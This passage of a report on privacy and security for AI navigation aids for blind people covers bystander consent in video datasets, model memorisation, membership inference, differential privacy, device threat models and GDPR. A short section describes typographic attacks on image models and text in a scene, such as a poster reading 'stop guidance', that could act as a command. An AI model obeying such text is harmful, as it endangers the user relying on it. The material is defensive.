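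Two datasets of photographs taken by blind people show how large the risk is. *VizWiz-Priv* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses pictures that blind people took with an app to ask remote helpers about what they had photographed. Of 44,799 pictures, 5,537 (about 12%) showed private content. The team marked 8,862 private regions in them, about a third of which were faces. Others included letters, computer screens and miscellaneous papers.

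The photographers had accepted terms that let the app's operators release their pictures after removing identifying details. The team therefore cut out every private region. In one version of the dataset, software filled the holes with invented content that matched the surroundings, and in another with a plain average colour. The team also cut the same shapes out of pictures with nothing private in them, to keep a model from learning to recognise private pictures by their holes.

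Even careful reviewers disagree about what is private. Two experts independently examined 250 of the pictures and disagreed about whether 26 of them contained anything private. At that rate, they would disagree on about 1,400 of the 13,626 pictures that the team annotated. A team that releases every disputed picture is relying on the less cautious reviewer each time.

Removing private content afterwards also means somebody has to see it first. The BIV-Priv dataset uses props to avoid this. Stangl's *Safeguarding Private Visual Information* describes a plan to send blind participants objects such as fake documents, with instructions in braille and through a QR code. Tseng, Sharma and colleagues (2024) report in *BIV-Priv-Seg* that 26 blind photographers took 1,176 pictures of 16 kinds of prop, including a medical record, a pill bottle and a pregnancy test. They photographed each kind both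 in the foreground and in the background.

Some pictures still showed the photographer's own identifying details, although the photographers knew that the pictures were for research and had fake objects to photograph. Two trained researchers independently checked every picture for such details, and three discussed any picture that only one had flagged. They removed 148 pictures, or 13%. A camera that runs continuously in someone's home would probably capture more of these details. Software could not have replaced the reviewers, since all the models that Tseng and colleagues tested were worse than people at locating the props. The models had most trouble with small objects, objects without text and pictures that contained nothing private.

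### What a venue's permission covers

The AI Guide Dog team filmed only in public places where "relevant authorities" had agreed beforehand, and released only the videos those authorities approved for release. The paper doesn't identify the authorities. A manager can give permission to film in a library or a grocery store, but it is less clear who could consent on behalf of the people on a Pittsburgh street. The paper also doesn't describe blurring faces.

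Permission from a venue is still worth having because the manager can suggest a quiet hour, keep the person recording away from the pharmacy counter, put up a notice and tell staff what to say to anyone who complains. It also gives the team an answer to the objection that nobody can ask everyone. Someone who passes 200 people in an hour and takes half a minute to explain the project to each would need 100 minutes to ask them all. CNIL acknowledges that getting consent from people in the background can be practically impossible.

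Requiring consent from everyone filmed would also hurt blind users. Jadhav and colleagues found that their model often made mistakes around moving pedestrians, and a team that could film only empty pavements would have no way to correct those mistakes.

But a manager's interests differ from those of the people in the store. The store may like the publicity, while a customer may be buying a pregnancy test or hiding from a former partner. Customers who walk past a notice have accepted, at most, that someone is filming in the shop that day. They haven't agreed to let strangers download the video for years and search it with software that doesn't exist yet. Customers who don't know they were recorded can't ask the team to remove the video. The people recording in AI Guide Dog's indoor venues had instructions to turn at every opportunity, so they may have passed the same customers several times.

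A venue's permission therefore justifies filming there, but not publishing recognisable faces. In a shop, the team could film before opening time with 20 recruits playing customers, all of whom have signed a form consenting to the footage's release. Training a model to predict turns requires footage of people in the aisles, but they don't have to be strangers. On a street, where the team can't recruit everyone, it could post notices at both ends of the block and cover every face in the video before anyone outside the team sees it.

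### Labelling and the Kenyan reviewers

Training usually requires labels, and labelling usually requires people to watch the footage. For *Ego4D*, two annotators independently described each video, pausing repeatedly to write a sentence about each thing the wearer did. The annotators worked at two sites in Africa, and annotation took more than 250,000 hours. AI Guide Dog needed less human viewing because software identified turns from compass readings, though people still had to relabel indoor junctions.

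In late February 2026, Swedish journalists revealed that employees of a Meta subcontractor in Kenya had been reviewing clips from customers' smart glasses to help develop AI tools. The workers saw people using the toilet, undressing and having sex, according to Nag (2026), in *De sitter og gransker dypt intimt datamateriale*, an article about the reporter Julia Lindblom.

An ordinary request for help could send footage to human reviewers. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) reports that human contractors can see some of the images wearers send to Meta's AI assistant. Meta's terms for its AI services allow people to review what users send. Blind wearers have more reason than most to ask the assistant to describe a room, and they are less likely to notice who else is in the picture.

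The customers' lawsuit against Meta now includes bystanders, and an amended complaint of August 31 alleges that the footage went to Sama, a company in Nairobi, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026). The new claims concern "millions" of bystanders, according to Dupré's *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (2026). A court would have to decide whether these allegations are true and whether the terms gave customers enough warning.

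By November, Sama had told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, and it blamed lawsuits, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Sama had also faced older lawsuits over its content moderation for Facebook, so the glasses may have had little to do with the closure. When a labelling company closes, it may have no staff left to delete its clients' footage. Keeping the video on the team's own server and letting labellers view it without downloading it would largely avoid this problem.

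### Protecting bystanders before release

The teams that collected recent first-person datasets protected bystanders in very different ways. For SANPO, company employees volunteered to record videos, then checked their own footage and deleted any that broke the guidelines. Software blurred faces and number plates before the team uploaded the videos to its cloud storage. The team calculated the distance to each surface before blurring, because blurred patches would have caused errors. It did not film indoors, for legal and privacy reasons.

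Each university or laboratory that contributed to *Ego4D* set its own policy. These policies generally required either a controlled setting where everyone had consented or a public place with faces blurred. Participants agreed to leave their faces visible in 612 hours of video. Blurring faces does not disguise voices, and at least 1,900 of the dataset's 2,535 hours with sound fall outside those 612 hours.

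The non-assistive dataset *Ego-OSCAR* (2026) is a useful comparison because its contributors avoided filming on streets. They filmed their own cooking and laundry with permission from whoever owned the space. Visitors and other household members still appeared in the footage, so software blurred faces and screens.

| Dataset | Where people filmed | Who agreed | Covered before release | Terms of release |
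|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANPO (2023) | Streets, parks and trails | The recorders | Faces and number plates | Open licence; anyone may reuse it with credit |
| *Ego4D* (2021) | Homes, workplaces, public places | The wearers, and others in controlled settings | Faces and other identifying details in public places | The project's own licence |
| AI Guide Dog (2025) | Libraries, a university hall, a shop, streets, a park | "Relevant authorities" | No face redaction described | Part of the dataset, online |
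| *Ego-OSCAR* (2026) | Mostly household settings | The contributors and the owners of the spaces | Faces and screens | Permissive licence |

SANPO is the best example to follow for a navigation dataset because its team redacted the videos before copies could spread. However, its licence allows nearly any use, so it also offers the least control after release. Earlier tests showed that blurring software misses some faces in walking video, and the number of missed faces grows with the dataset. If each of AI Guide Dog's 6.2 million original frames showed one face, a 1% miss rate would leave 62,000 faces unblurred.

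Ethics committees are another safeguard, though not every team uses one. Tseng and colleagues had approval from their universities' review boards before they checked the photographs. *EgoTools* (2026), which presents a dataset of first-person videos of people using tools, states that its team sought no formal ethics review. The team obtained consent from its participants and removed names and contact details from the released records. The paper also says that the dataset isn't intended for identifying people, but that statement can't prevent anyone who has the files from using them that way.

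### Training on customers' pictures

A company with a popular assistive app may not need to recruit people to record data, because its customers send it pictures every day. Tseng and colleagues warn that companies may keep these pictures to train AI models and earn licensing income.

The services make different promises about how they use data. The terms of the app behind VizWiz-Priv explicitly allowed its operators to publish photographs as datasets. Be My Eyes shares data with Microsoft through a partnership to improve AI for accessibility. Google says it will not train AI on images sent to the assistant in its new glasses. Companies can change these promises when they update their terms, so a buyer should save a dated copy of the terms.

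The buyer should also ask whether training is on or off by default, whether it covers live video as well as photographs, and whether the company removes faces or only account details. Even without the owner's name, a video can show their kitchen, letters and children. A fair arrangement would leave training off by default, let the customer donate individual clips, and redact other people from those clips before anyone labels them.

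### Withdrawing from a dataset

*Ego4D*'s wearers may withdraw at any time. A team can prepare for withdrawals by giving every clip a code and keeping a separate, locked list of who recorded it. *Ego-OSCAR* publishes a salted hash in place of each contributor's name, a code computed from the name and a secret value. The hash shows which clips came from the same contributor without revealing who that is, though anyone who obtained the secret value could test names against it.

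Bystanders have no code that identifies their clips, and CNIL notes that people who don't know about a recording are unlikely to ask for its deletion. A team could publish the places, dates and times at which it filmed, so that a bystander could write to the team, "I was in the library at four o'clock on Tuesday, in a red coat." The team can then find and delete the clip without running face recognition on everyone. It should publish new versions of the dataset without the withdrawn clips, and require anyone who holds an older version to delete it.

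A team that releases a dataset for open download can't recall the copies people have made, and deleting a clip doesn't change a model already trained on it. To remove the clip's influence with certainty, the team would have to retrain the model without it.

### What a trained model remembers

A model has memorised something when its output reveals details of a particular training example that could not be inferred from general patterns. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its errors. The model can learn what a kerb looks like from thousands of kerbs, but it may be able to reduce its error on an unusual picture only by retaining something specific to that picture. Memorisation is more likely when the model is trained on the same picture many times.

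First-person video is very repetitive. In AI Guide Dog's training data, each frame can appear in 11 examples, once as the current frame and up to ten times as part of the preceding five seconds. Training went through the data 30 times, so the model could process one frame 330 times and a bystander visible in 30 frames nearly 10,000 times. The model's output could reveal little of this footage, because the frames are small and grey and the model only scores three directions. A vision-language model that produces free text has many more ways to reveal retained details, such as a name on a letter.

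Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models that learn to match pictures with captions retain details of individual training pictures. They trained one model with a given picture in its training data and another without it. They then gave each model only the caption, had it find the closest matches in a separate public collection, and checked whether those matches contained objects that were in the original picture but not in its caption. The model that had trained on the picture did better, which showed that it had retained details the caption left out. The effect was still significant in a model trained on 50 million pictures. Randomly altering the captions during training reduced the effect considerably, with a moderate loss of performance. Because the study did not cover models that describe pictures, a developer would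 need to test such a model directly.

An attacker may be able to learn something private without recovering a picture. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record, such as a photograph, was in the training data. The attacker gives the model the photograph and measures how confidently it predicts the matching text. If the model is unusually confident compared with similar models that never trained on the photograph, that suggests the photograph was in the training data. If it was, and the data came from an app for blind people, the person who took the photograph is probably blind.

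A positive result is less reliable when the attacker tests many photographs and few of them were in the training data. Suppose an attack flags 5% of the photographs that were in the data and 0.1% of those that weren't. Among 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 were in the data, it would flag 50 correctly and 99 wrongly. An employer who tests one applicant's photograph, and already has good reason to suspect it was in the data, could be more confident in a positive result.

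Published success rates for these attacks on large models are often unreliable. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr examined eight test sets. They separated training records from the rest more accurately than the leading attacks did, without using the model, because the two groups differed in other ways. The attacks may therefore have been detecting differences such as the age of a document. A developer can avoid this problem when testing its own model by setting aside a random tenth of the clips before training, then checking whether an attack can distinguish them from the clips used for training.

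### Training without collecting the video

Federated learning trains a shared model while the recordings stay on users' phones. In each of many rounds, a server sends the current model to the phones, each phone trains it briefly on its own data and returns only the changes to the model's numbers, and the server averages those changes. The method suits turn prediction well because a phone can use its compass to label its own frames without a human reviewer.

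The changes that a phone sends to the server can still reveal its pictures. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) reconstructed training images by searching for images that would have produced the same changes. The attack works best when a phone trains on only a few pictures at a time. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined changes from many phones, makes the attack much harder, but it doesn't stop the finished model from memorising training data.

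Federated learning also conflicts with short retention. A phone that overwrites frames after five seconds has nothing left to train on when it is charging overnight. To take part, it would have to store hours of video of strangers, who would have no more say in it than before. Differences in phones' cameras, batteries and routes can also slow training and reduce accuracy. Federated learning is reasonable for users who have already decided to save certain clips, but it doesn't justify saving all footage.

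### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one includes an extra record. A training method M satisfies the guarantee if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The privacy parameter ε controls how far the two probabilities can differ and, as with noisy locations, a smaller value protects people better. The other parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. It should be far below one divided by the number of records.

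To do this, the software calculates how each training example would change the model and scales down any change above a set limit. It then adds the changes together, adds random noise to the sum and uses the result to update the model. Every round reveals a little more about the training data, so the software also keeps a running total of the privacy loss.

The value of ε limits an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the data. If δ is negligible, this limit follows the formula given earlier for two possible locations, with ε in place of ε·d. The limit is 62% for an ε of 0.5, 73% for an ε of 1 and 99.97% for an ε of 8. Real attacks usually succeed much less often, but a supplier that advertises differential privacy with an ε of 8 is guaranteeing very little.

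The supplier also has to define what counts as one record. If it is a single frame, a man who appears in 30 frames gets a weaker guarantee, with an ε of 30 instead of 1. Protecting whole clips would cover anyone who appears in only one of them. But AI Guide Dog's 57 hours, in clips of two to ten minutes, make between 342 and 1,710 clips, and hiding the effect of one clip among so few takes a lot of noise. Protecting each of the eight recorders would take so much noise that the model could probably learn almost nothing.

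In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) measured how much differentially private training reduces accuracy. On a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, they reached 81.4% accuracy with an ε of 8, whereas ordinary training exceeds 95%. Accuracy was much higher when they started from a model already trained on a huge separate collection. On a harder test with a thousand categories, that approach reached 86.7% with an ε of 8 and 83.8% with an ε of 0.5. But the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the people in the separate collection.

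Average accuracy can hide a loss that matters to a blind user. The noise and scaling used in differentially private training affect rare examples most, because few other examples reinforce them. The model might still recognise ordinary kerbs while getting worse at recognising temporary barriers or people in wheelchairs, so a developer should measure accuracy separately for rare hazards. Differential privacy also protects people only from what the trained model reveals. Employees can still watch the original video, and thieves can still copy it.

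### Choosing how to release the data

Releasing a dataset openly lets other researchers check the results, lets small teams build on them, and means fewer people have to film the same streets again. Waghmare and colleagues report that Project Guideline, a mobile app that helps people with low vision walk and run independently, trains its models on SANPO. A team that doesn't share its dataset may protect the bystanders in its own videos but cause other teams to record more bystanders.

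| Release route | What outsiders receive | Main remaining risk | If someone withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | The files | Any use, by anyone, with future software | Copies stay in circulation |
| Signed licence | The files | A breach that the team never discovers | The team can order known recipients to delete them |
| Extracted data only | Numbers calculated from the pictures | Later methods may recover the pictures | Depends on the terms |
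| Trained model only | The model | Memorisation and membership inference | The team must retrain and replace it |
| Supervised access | Results that the team has checked | Private detail hidden in the results | The team deletes its own copy |

With supervised access, researchers send their code to the team's server or work there through a remote connection, and a team member checks what they take away. Part of this is already common practice. *Ego4D*, for example, withholds the correct answers for its test videos and scores submitted results on its own server. However, someone has to pay for the server and the checking, and the team can turn away critics. A remote connection may also not work with a screen reader, which would exclude blind researchers from data about blind people's lives.

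For the phone in the running example, the team could openly release two frames per second at 128 by 128 pixels, with solid masks over the faces and a turn label for each frame. The release would leave out sound and GPS. AI Guide Dog used pictures of that size and turn labels to train its models for walks without a destination, so other researchers could repeat most of that work. The team could keep the full-size originals under supervised access and delete them by a published date.

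## Securing the phone, the connection and the stored recordings

Deleting recordings by a published date protects the people in them only if nobody has already copied the files, which would be a loss of secrecy. Someone could also compromise an assistive device's integrity by tampering with it so that it gives wrong or late directions. Most privacy reviews concentrate on secrecy, but a blind pedestrian who follows wrong directions may be hurt within seconds.

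### A threat model for the hour's walk

A threat model lists what is worth stealing or altering, who might try, and where they could do it. If the developer follows the retention periods suggested earlier, the chest-worn phone that analyses two frames a second holds only about ten small grey frames (164 KB) at any moment, along with the route so far and any clips the user has saved. The user's account is worth more to most thieves, because it identifies a disabled person and may include their contacts and live location. Attackers might want to alter the obstacle warnings, the stored map, the list of trusted contacts or the model itself.

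| Place | Who might try | What they could learn | What they could alter or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Someone who sets up a misleading scene or jams GPS | Nothing | Obstacle detection, position |
| Navigation app | A thief holding the unlocked phone | Saved clips, the route so far | Settings, trusted contacts |
| Other apps on the phone | A partner who installs a tracking app, or a criminal | Location, movements, sometimes the screen | Warnings, by drowning them out or draining the battery |
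| Link to glasses or headphones | Someone within radio range | Sound, and images if the glasses supply them | Spoken warnings |
| Network | Whoever runs a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot | Which services the app contacts, and when | Answers from a server, by delaying or blocking them |
| Cloud account | Anyone who knows or guesses the password | Uploaded pictures, shared location | Contacts, settings, stored clips |
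| The maker's staff | A curious or bribed employee | Whatever the servers keep | The app or model, for every user |
| Supplier | Attackers who break into the AI provider | Whatever the app sends it | Descriptions that the user hears |
| Legal demand | Police, or the other side in a lawsuit | Anything the user or a company has kept | Rarely anything |

For most products, it makes sense to deal with lost phones, shared passwords and server security before radio attacks. Attacking a radio link takes equipment and requires getting close to one particular person. A former partner who still knows the password needs no technical skill, and a break-in at the maker's server could expose every customer.

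### Wrong and late instructions

The best-documented integrity failures happen without an attacker. In Zandi and colleagues' comparison of navigation systems, a camera-equipped cane had a delay of 4.82 seconds, so a user walking at 0.72 metres a second would cover nearly 3.5 metres before hearing about an obstacle. A sensor belt in the same comparison detected 98% of obstacles straight ahead but only 67% of drop-offs.

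AI models that describe scenes can also hallucinate, reporting objects or positions that aren't real. Zandi and colleagues describe a test in which people reached for objects with help from either a cloud model or a local system. The cloud model's hallucinations led to wrong directions, and the local system was less prone to hallucinating. The test shows that these errors occur, but it doesn't show how often they would injure a pedestrian, because reaching for a cup is much safer than crossing a road.

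Words and patterns in a scene can mislead a model too. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, and their CLIP model, which matches pictures with written labels, classified the apple as an iPod. Other researchers have fooled image classifiers with printed patterns. These experiments involved no blind pedestrians and used older models that were far less capable than current assistants. They can help testers decide what to test, but they are poor evidence of how often a current device would fail. An innocent scene, such as a shop window with a life-size photograph of a doorway on it, could cause the same kind of mistake.

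The app should treat text in the camera's view only as something to read aloud, never as a command, so that a poster saying "stop guidance" cannot stop the guidance. A depth sensor can catch some other errors, such as mistaking a picture of a corridor for a real one, because it can detect that the picture is flat. The app should never tell someone that a road is safe to cross based only on a vision-language model's description.

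### Known flaws and breaches

There seems to be no public report of a break-in at Be My Eyes or a similar visual assistance service. That is weak evidence of good security, because a small company may not notice an intrusion and researchers may never have examined its servers. Even if every breach were reported, ten services that had each run for five years without one could still have a true breach rate of about 6% a year, which would give any one of them a 46% chance of a breach within ten years. The best-known exposure of such images, in which contractors viewed footage from Meta's glasses, did not require a break-in.

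TechRadar's *Top photo ID apps leak user data* describes the closest recent comparison, a leak from ordinary photo-identification apps that is thought to have affected more than 150,000 people and included GPS coordinates. Researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found an entry in the databases of a kind that bots often leave when they scan the internet for unsecured databases. This suggests that a bot had reached the data, but not that anyone had copied it. A visual assistance service that left its databases unsecured could expose blind people's pictures and where they live.

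Arntz (2026), in *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*, reports that a researcher got past a protection against unauthorised software on Meta's camera glasses. The bypass wasn't easy, and it was a demonstration rather than an attack on a wearer. But it shows that buyers can't assume their glasses run only the maker's software, particularly if they buy them second-hand.

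CNIL's collection repeats warnings from 2015 and 2019 that smart glasses are open to malware, data theft, spying and attacks that take control of the device. It adds that small processors and batteries can restrict strong encryption, that portable devices are easy to lose, and that updates are harder to maintain securely. These warnings are general and don't include incident counts. The point about encryption applies more to glasses and canes than to a phone, since a current phone could probably encrypt all 118 MB of frames from the hour's walk in less than a second.

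### Protecting what the phone holds

Hardware-backed encryption keeps the key in a protected chip, so someone who steals a locked phone can't read its storage. It does much less if the phone is unlocked when it is snatched. The app can still protect saved clips by encrypting each one with a public key, which can encrypt a file but not decrypt it. The matching private key stays locked in the chip until the user enters a passcode or gives a fingerprint, so the app can save a clip during a walk without being able to play it back.

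Frames that the phone analyses and discards should never reach its storage. Phone storage often retains a deleted file for a while, so writing a frame and deleting it five seconds later may leave a recoverable copy. Keeping the frames only in working memory avoids this risk, provided that crash reports don't include them.

Location and video need separate encryption keys so that people can open only the data they need. An engineer investigating why the device missed a kerb needs the clip but not the route, and a relative can check that the user got home without seeing any video. The team can also give each training clip stored on a server its own key. Destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the clip unreadable, including forgotten backups, but doesn't affect copies that somebody has already decrypted.

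Narrow permissions limit what an attacker gains by taking over the app. Tech Times UK's *Smart Glasses Could Be Watching You Back* (2026) reports a Cybernews comparison of the companion apps for seven brands of AI glasses, in which Meta's app requested the most permissions, 70. The count is a crude measure, since one permission for constant location access can expose more information than a dozen minor permissions. The navigation app in the running example needs the camera, location during the walk and perhaps Bluetooth for headphones. It doesn't need the user's contacts or photo library.

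Android's accessibility permission lets an app read the screen and press buttons. Screen readers need it, but criminals also want it so that their malware can operate banking apps. Blind users may be used to granting it to screen readers, but an obstacle detector should work without it, so a request for it from such an app is suspicious.

### Connections, staff and updates

When a phone first connects to glasses or headphones, some pairing methods don't verify the identity of the other device, so a nearby attacker could impersonate either one. With authenticated pairing, each device produces a six-digit code, and the user confirms that the codes match. An impostor who had to guess would have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. For a blind user, both devices can speak the code, which is safe in public because the code is useless after pairing.

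Encryption between the phone and the server prevents a hotspot's owner from seeing the pictures the app sends or changing the answers it receives, as long as the app verifies that it has reached the right server. The owner can still see when the app sends data and can block the connection, which is another reason to generate obstacle warnings on the phone itself.

An access log records who opened a clip, when and why. Employees who can open clips shouldn't be able to edit the log. It won't stop the first improper viewing by staff, but it can help the company discover the viewing and tell the user. Companies can also reduce what they have to surrender to a court by not holding the decryption key for users' clips, though the court could still obtain account records and dates.

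The maker has to keep issuing updates for as long as people use the device. The European Data Protection Supervisor, whose advice CNIL includes, recommends regular updates for long-term security. Envision's possible closure shows that the maker of an assistive app can run into financial trouble while people still use the app, so a buyer should ask who would fix a serious flaw if the company stopped trading. The phone should install only updates that carry the maker's digital signature, and never during a walk. The maker should rerun its obstacle tests before releasing each update, because an update that repairs the encryption can still break kerb detection.

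### An encrypted smart cane

Few of the studies that Zandi and colleagues reviewed included security engineering. One exception is a smart cane by Tsantikidou, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2025). It communicates with mobile devices and cloud services over LoRa, a low-power radio system that sends small amounts of data over long distances. The cane encrypts those messages with CLEFIA, a Sony cipher suited to devices with limited computing power.

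CLEFIA encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. A GPS position stored as two eight-byte numbers, as in the running example, fills exactly one block. If a cane encrypted each position separately with the same key, the same position would always produce the same encrypted block. An eavesdropper couldn't read the location but could tell that the user had returned to it. Including a counter that changes with every message prevents this.

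Encryption alone doesn't guarantee integrity either. Someone could record a genuine call for help and send it again the next day, or alter an encrypted message without being able to read it. The cane can include a counter value in each message and add an authentication code, a short value calculated from the message and a secret key. The receiver then rejects any message with a wrong code or an old counter value. Buyers should ask whether a device has both protections, since a product described as encrypted may have neither.

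Zandi and colleagues write that the cane preserves real-time performance, but they give no figures for delay or battery use. Measurements from a small Bluetooth module give a rough idea of how much time and energy security software could add. *A Survey on the Security Challenges of Low-Power Wireless Communication Protocols* reports that the module took 2.7 seconds and 7.9 millijoules to start up, read a temperature and send three short messages. With its security software disabled, it took 0.355 seconds and 0.73 millijoules. The software wasn't encrypting anything in this test, so the difference comes from starting it up, mainly its random number generator.

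The extra energy would hardly matter to a cane, since a small battery holding one watt-hour could supply it about 500,000 times. But a user would walk 1.7 metres in the extra 2.3 seconds, which could matter a lot. The cane should therefore prepare its security software once, when the user switches it on, and should always deliver an obstacle warning to the user's hand before sending it over the radio.

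Encryption's effect on delay and battery life is straightforward to measure. *Enhanced Security of Bidirectional Communication in IoT-Driven Utility Networks* compared five encryption methods over LoRaWAN, a network standard that uses LoRa radio. The researchers sent 100 messages with each method at each distance and logged the time from the start of transmission until the receiver had recovered the data. They used electricity-meter readings, so the timings don't transfer directly to a cane, but its maker could repeat the procedure with position messages and also record battery drain.

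The cane is a good model for protecting positions and alerts, but not video, because LoRa is too slow. Even at five kilobits a second, which is fast for LoRa, a single small greyscale frame would take 26 seconds to send.

### When part of the system fails

None of the studies in Zandi and colleagues' survey specifies what its system guarantees when something fails. This is a serious omission, because if the app crashes and goes silent, a user can easily assume the path is clear.

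*An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (Akarma, Ahmad and Syed, 2026) describes an $88 prototype that works entirely offline. The cane reads its sensors, runs its AI model and vibrates its handle in separate processes, with a fail-safe for sensing. This separation means that a crash in the AI model needn't stop the cane from detecting nearby objects.

The phone in the running example could run a separate process to check whether the camera and model are still working. If this process raised the alarm after two missed frames, the user would have walked 72 centimetres by then. A distinctive vibration followed by "guidance stopped" would be hard to confuse with an ordinary message. If the whole phone shut down, only another device could raise the alarm, such as a watch that detected the lost connection.

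A security measure can endanger the user if it switches off obstacle warnings while they are crossing a road. An expired subscription, a wrong password or a suspicious login should therefore block uploads and access to saved clips but leave obstacle warnings on.

### Security steps that blind users can complete

Users can't make up for weak security by reading privacy policies. For *Digital privacy of smartphone camera-based assistive technology for users with visual disabilities*, Kim (2023) interviewed 30 people with visual disabilities, 24 of whom used Seeing AI, Be My Eyes or TapTapSee. Kim turned statements from the apps' privacy policies into true-or-false questions. The six TapTapSee users got 65% right about their own app, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The six people who had used none of the apps got 85%. The comparison is uncertain with so few TapTapSee users, but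 they often didn't know that the app's policy at the time allowed it to keep their pictures indefinitely.

Learning the answers didn't make people less willing to use the apps. TapTapSee's users scored their willingness at the maximum of 7 both before and after the quiz. Some of Kim's questions asked only whether they could use an app *if* it protected their privacy, so the scores don't prove that they accepted the risk. The interviews give clearer evidence. One participant said the benefit had "already far exceeded the risk of using the app", and others said they needed the apps to stay independent. People who depend on an app can't easily reject it if it's unsafe, so its default settings have to be safe.

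Many security steps are designed for people who can see. A warning icon may have no spoken label, and a login code may expire before a screen reader reaches it. If a screen reader reads a recovery code aloud on a bus, people nearby can hear it. Kaspersky, which sells security software, points out in *How people with visual impairments can stay safe from cyberthreats* that screen readers can't warn of threats on their own. When a login screen is inaccessible, some users must either ask a stranger for help or give up. One of Kim's participants was uncomfortable with Be My Eyes volunteers seeing a password as it was typed.

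*Inclusive by design* (2025) presents the ALIAS project, which develops alternative login methods for blind and low-vision users, and *Usability Assessment of the OnlyKey Hardware Two-Factor Authentication Key* (2023) examines a physical security key with the same groups. A product team can run its own test by asking several blind people to pair the glasses, recover a locked account, install an update and remove a trusted contact, all without sighted help. If they can't finish, the team should count that as a security flaw, because people who can't use a security feature tend to switch it off or share their login details.

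### When a carer can follow the user

Several assistive devices include tracking as a safety feature. *An IoT Machine Learning-Based Mobile Sensors Unit for Visually Impaired People* describes a smart cane with an app that lets a guardian track the user in real time and alerts the guardian if the cane falls. Bappy and colleagues also present live location sharing and remote video as ways to keep SENSEYE's user safe. Both could help someone who is lost or hurt.

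The same features would let a relative or partner monitor an adult who doesn't want it. A guardian who receives one position every ten seconds gets 360 positions from the hour's walk, enough to show a visit to a lawyer, a clinic or a friend. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the person watching has legitimate access. A blind user may also miss the small icon that shows the phone is sharing its location. The relative who set up the phone may still know its passcode.

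The user should be the one to start sharing location or video, and sharing should end automatically, for example when the walk ends. The phone can announce who is watching, repeat this at intervals and keep a list it can read aloud of everyone who has viewed the location or video. Each contact should need separate permission for location and for video. A fall alert can give the user 30 seconds to cancel before sending a single location, which would also prevent a dropped cane from alarming the family.

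Letting the user stop sharing is the hardest part to design. If the app notifies the carer whenever the user turns sharing off, a controlling partner will demand an explanation. If it shows only "location unavailable", as it does when the signal is lost, a worried parent may call the police. The user could choose between these messages in advance, in a setting that the carer can't see or change. Users who want a relative to follow every walk should be able to choose that too, as long as the app occasionally asks them to confirm the choice when the relative is unlikely to be listening.

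## Checking a device against data protection and disability law

Using a device that keeps its recordings secure can still be unlawful, because data protection law also governs whether anyone may process pictures of strangers at all. The EU's main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain kept a similar version after leaving the EU. A reviewer can work through its questions in a fixed order, since the early answers often decide whether the later questions apply. The answers below are for the safest form of the running example, a phone worn on the chest that analyses two frames a second, overwrites each after about five seconds and transmits none.

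The newest guidance is the *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on October 13 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The EDPB describes the contents as preliminary reflections. The statement doesn't bind companies, as Rijo (2026) notes in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*. But the regulators who adopted it also investigate and fine companies, so a maker who ignores it is taking a risk. The statement is about glasses, though most of its reasoning also applies to phones worn on lanyards.

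### Whether the frames are personal data

Information about a living person is personal data if anyone could identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats capturing such information as processing, even if nobody stores it. Overwriting frames therefore reduces the risk, but data protection law still applies to them.

A friend could probably recognise the people closest to the camera, even in the small grey frames. The phone can't pick out the frames with recognisable people without examining every face, so the reviewer should treat the whole stream as personal data. The route is also personal data because it is about the user.

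### Who the controller is

The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data is processed, and has most of the legal duties. According to the EDPB, the controller can be the user, the device maker or the provider of a linked service, and two or more of them can share the role.

Cloud processing is easy to assess. The board gives the example of an AI provider that analyses a camera image with other people in it to answer the user's question. Such a provider can be a controller, and it can't leave its duties to the user, for instance by expecting a blind customer to explain the company's data practices to passers-by.

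Whether the maker is a controller is less certain when the frames stay on the phone. The maker never receives them, but it chose the frame rate, the resolution and the five seconds. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Jehovah's Witnesses community could be jointly responsible for notes its members took while preaching from door to door, even if it never saw them. A regulator might try the same argument against an app maker, but the comparison is weak because the community organised the preaching for its own ends and the maker has no use of its own for the frames. The maker of a fully local app is probably not a controller for the frames, but it is one for accounts, payments and anything the app uploads.

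Uploads also fall under a separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive. CNIL explains that smart glasses count as "terminal equipment", so a company needs the user's prior consent to store information on them or read it from them. The directive exempts what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has requested. Uploads needed to give the user directions to the station qualify, but uploads of weekly performance figures probably don't, even if the figures contain no names.

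### Whether the household exemption covers the user

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person acting in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". The leading case is Ryneš, which the Court of Justice decided in 2014. After attackers broke his windows, a Czech man fixed a camera under the eaves of his home. It filmed the entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite, recording onto a hard disk that overwrote itself when full. The recordings helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the camera's legality. The Court held that operating such a camera was not a purely personal activity when it covered even part of a public space.

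The EDPB insists that the exemption is narrow, but it doesn't take that reasoning literally, which would make every tourist who films with a phone a controller. It accepts that the exemption covers someone who shares a photo only with a friend or relative, or who uses the glasses for personal translation "in a private context". The exemption no longer applies when the user posts footage on a public social media account or uses the glasses for professional or political purposes.

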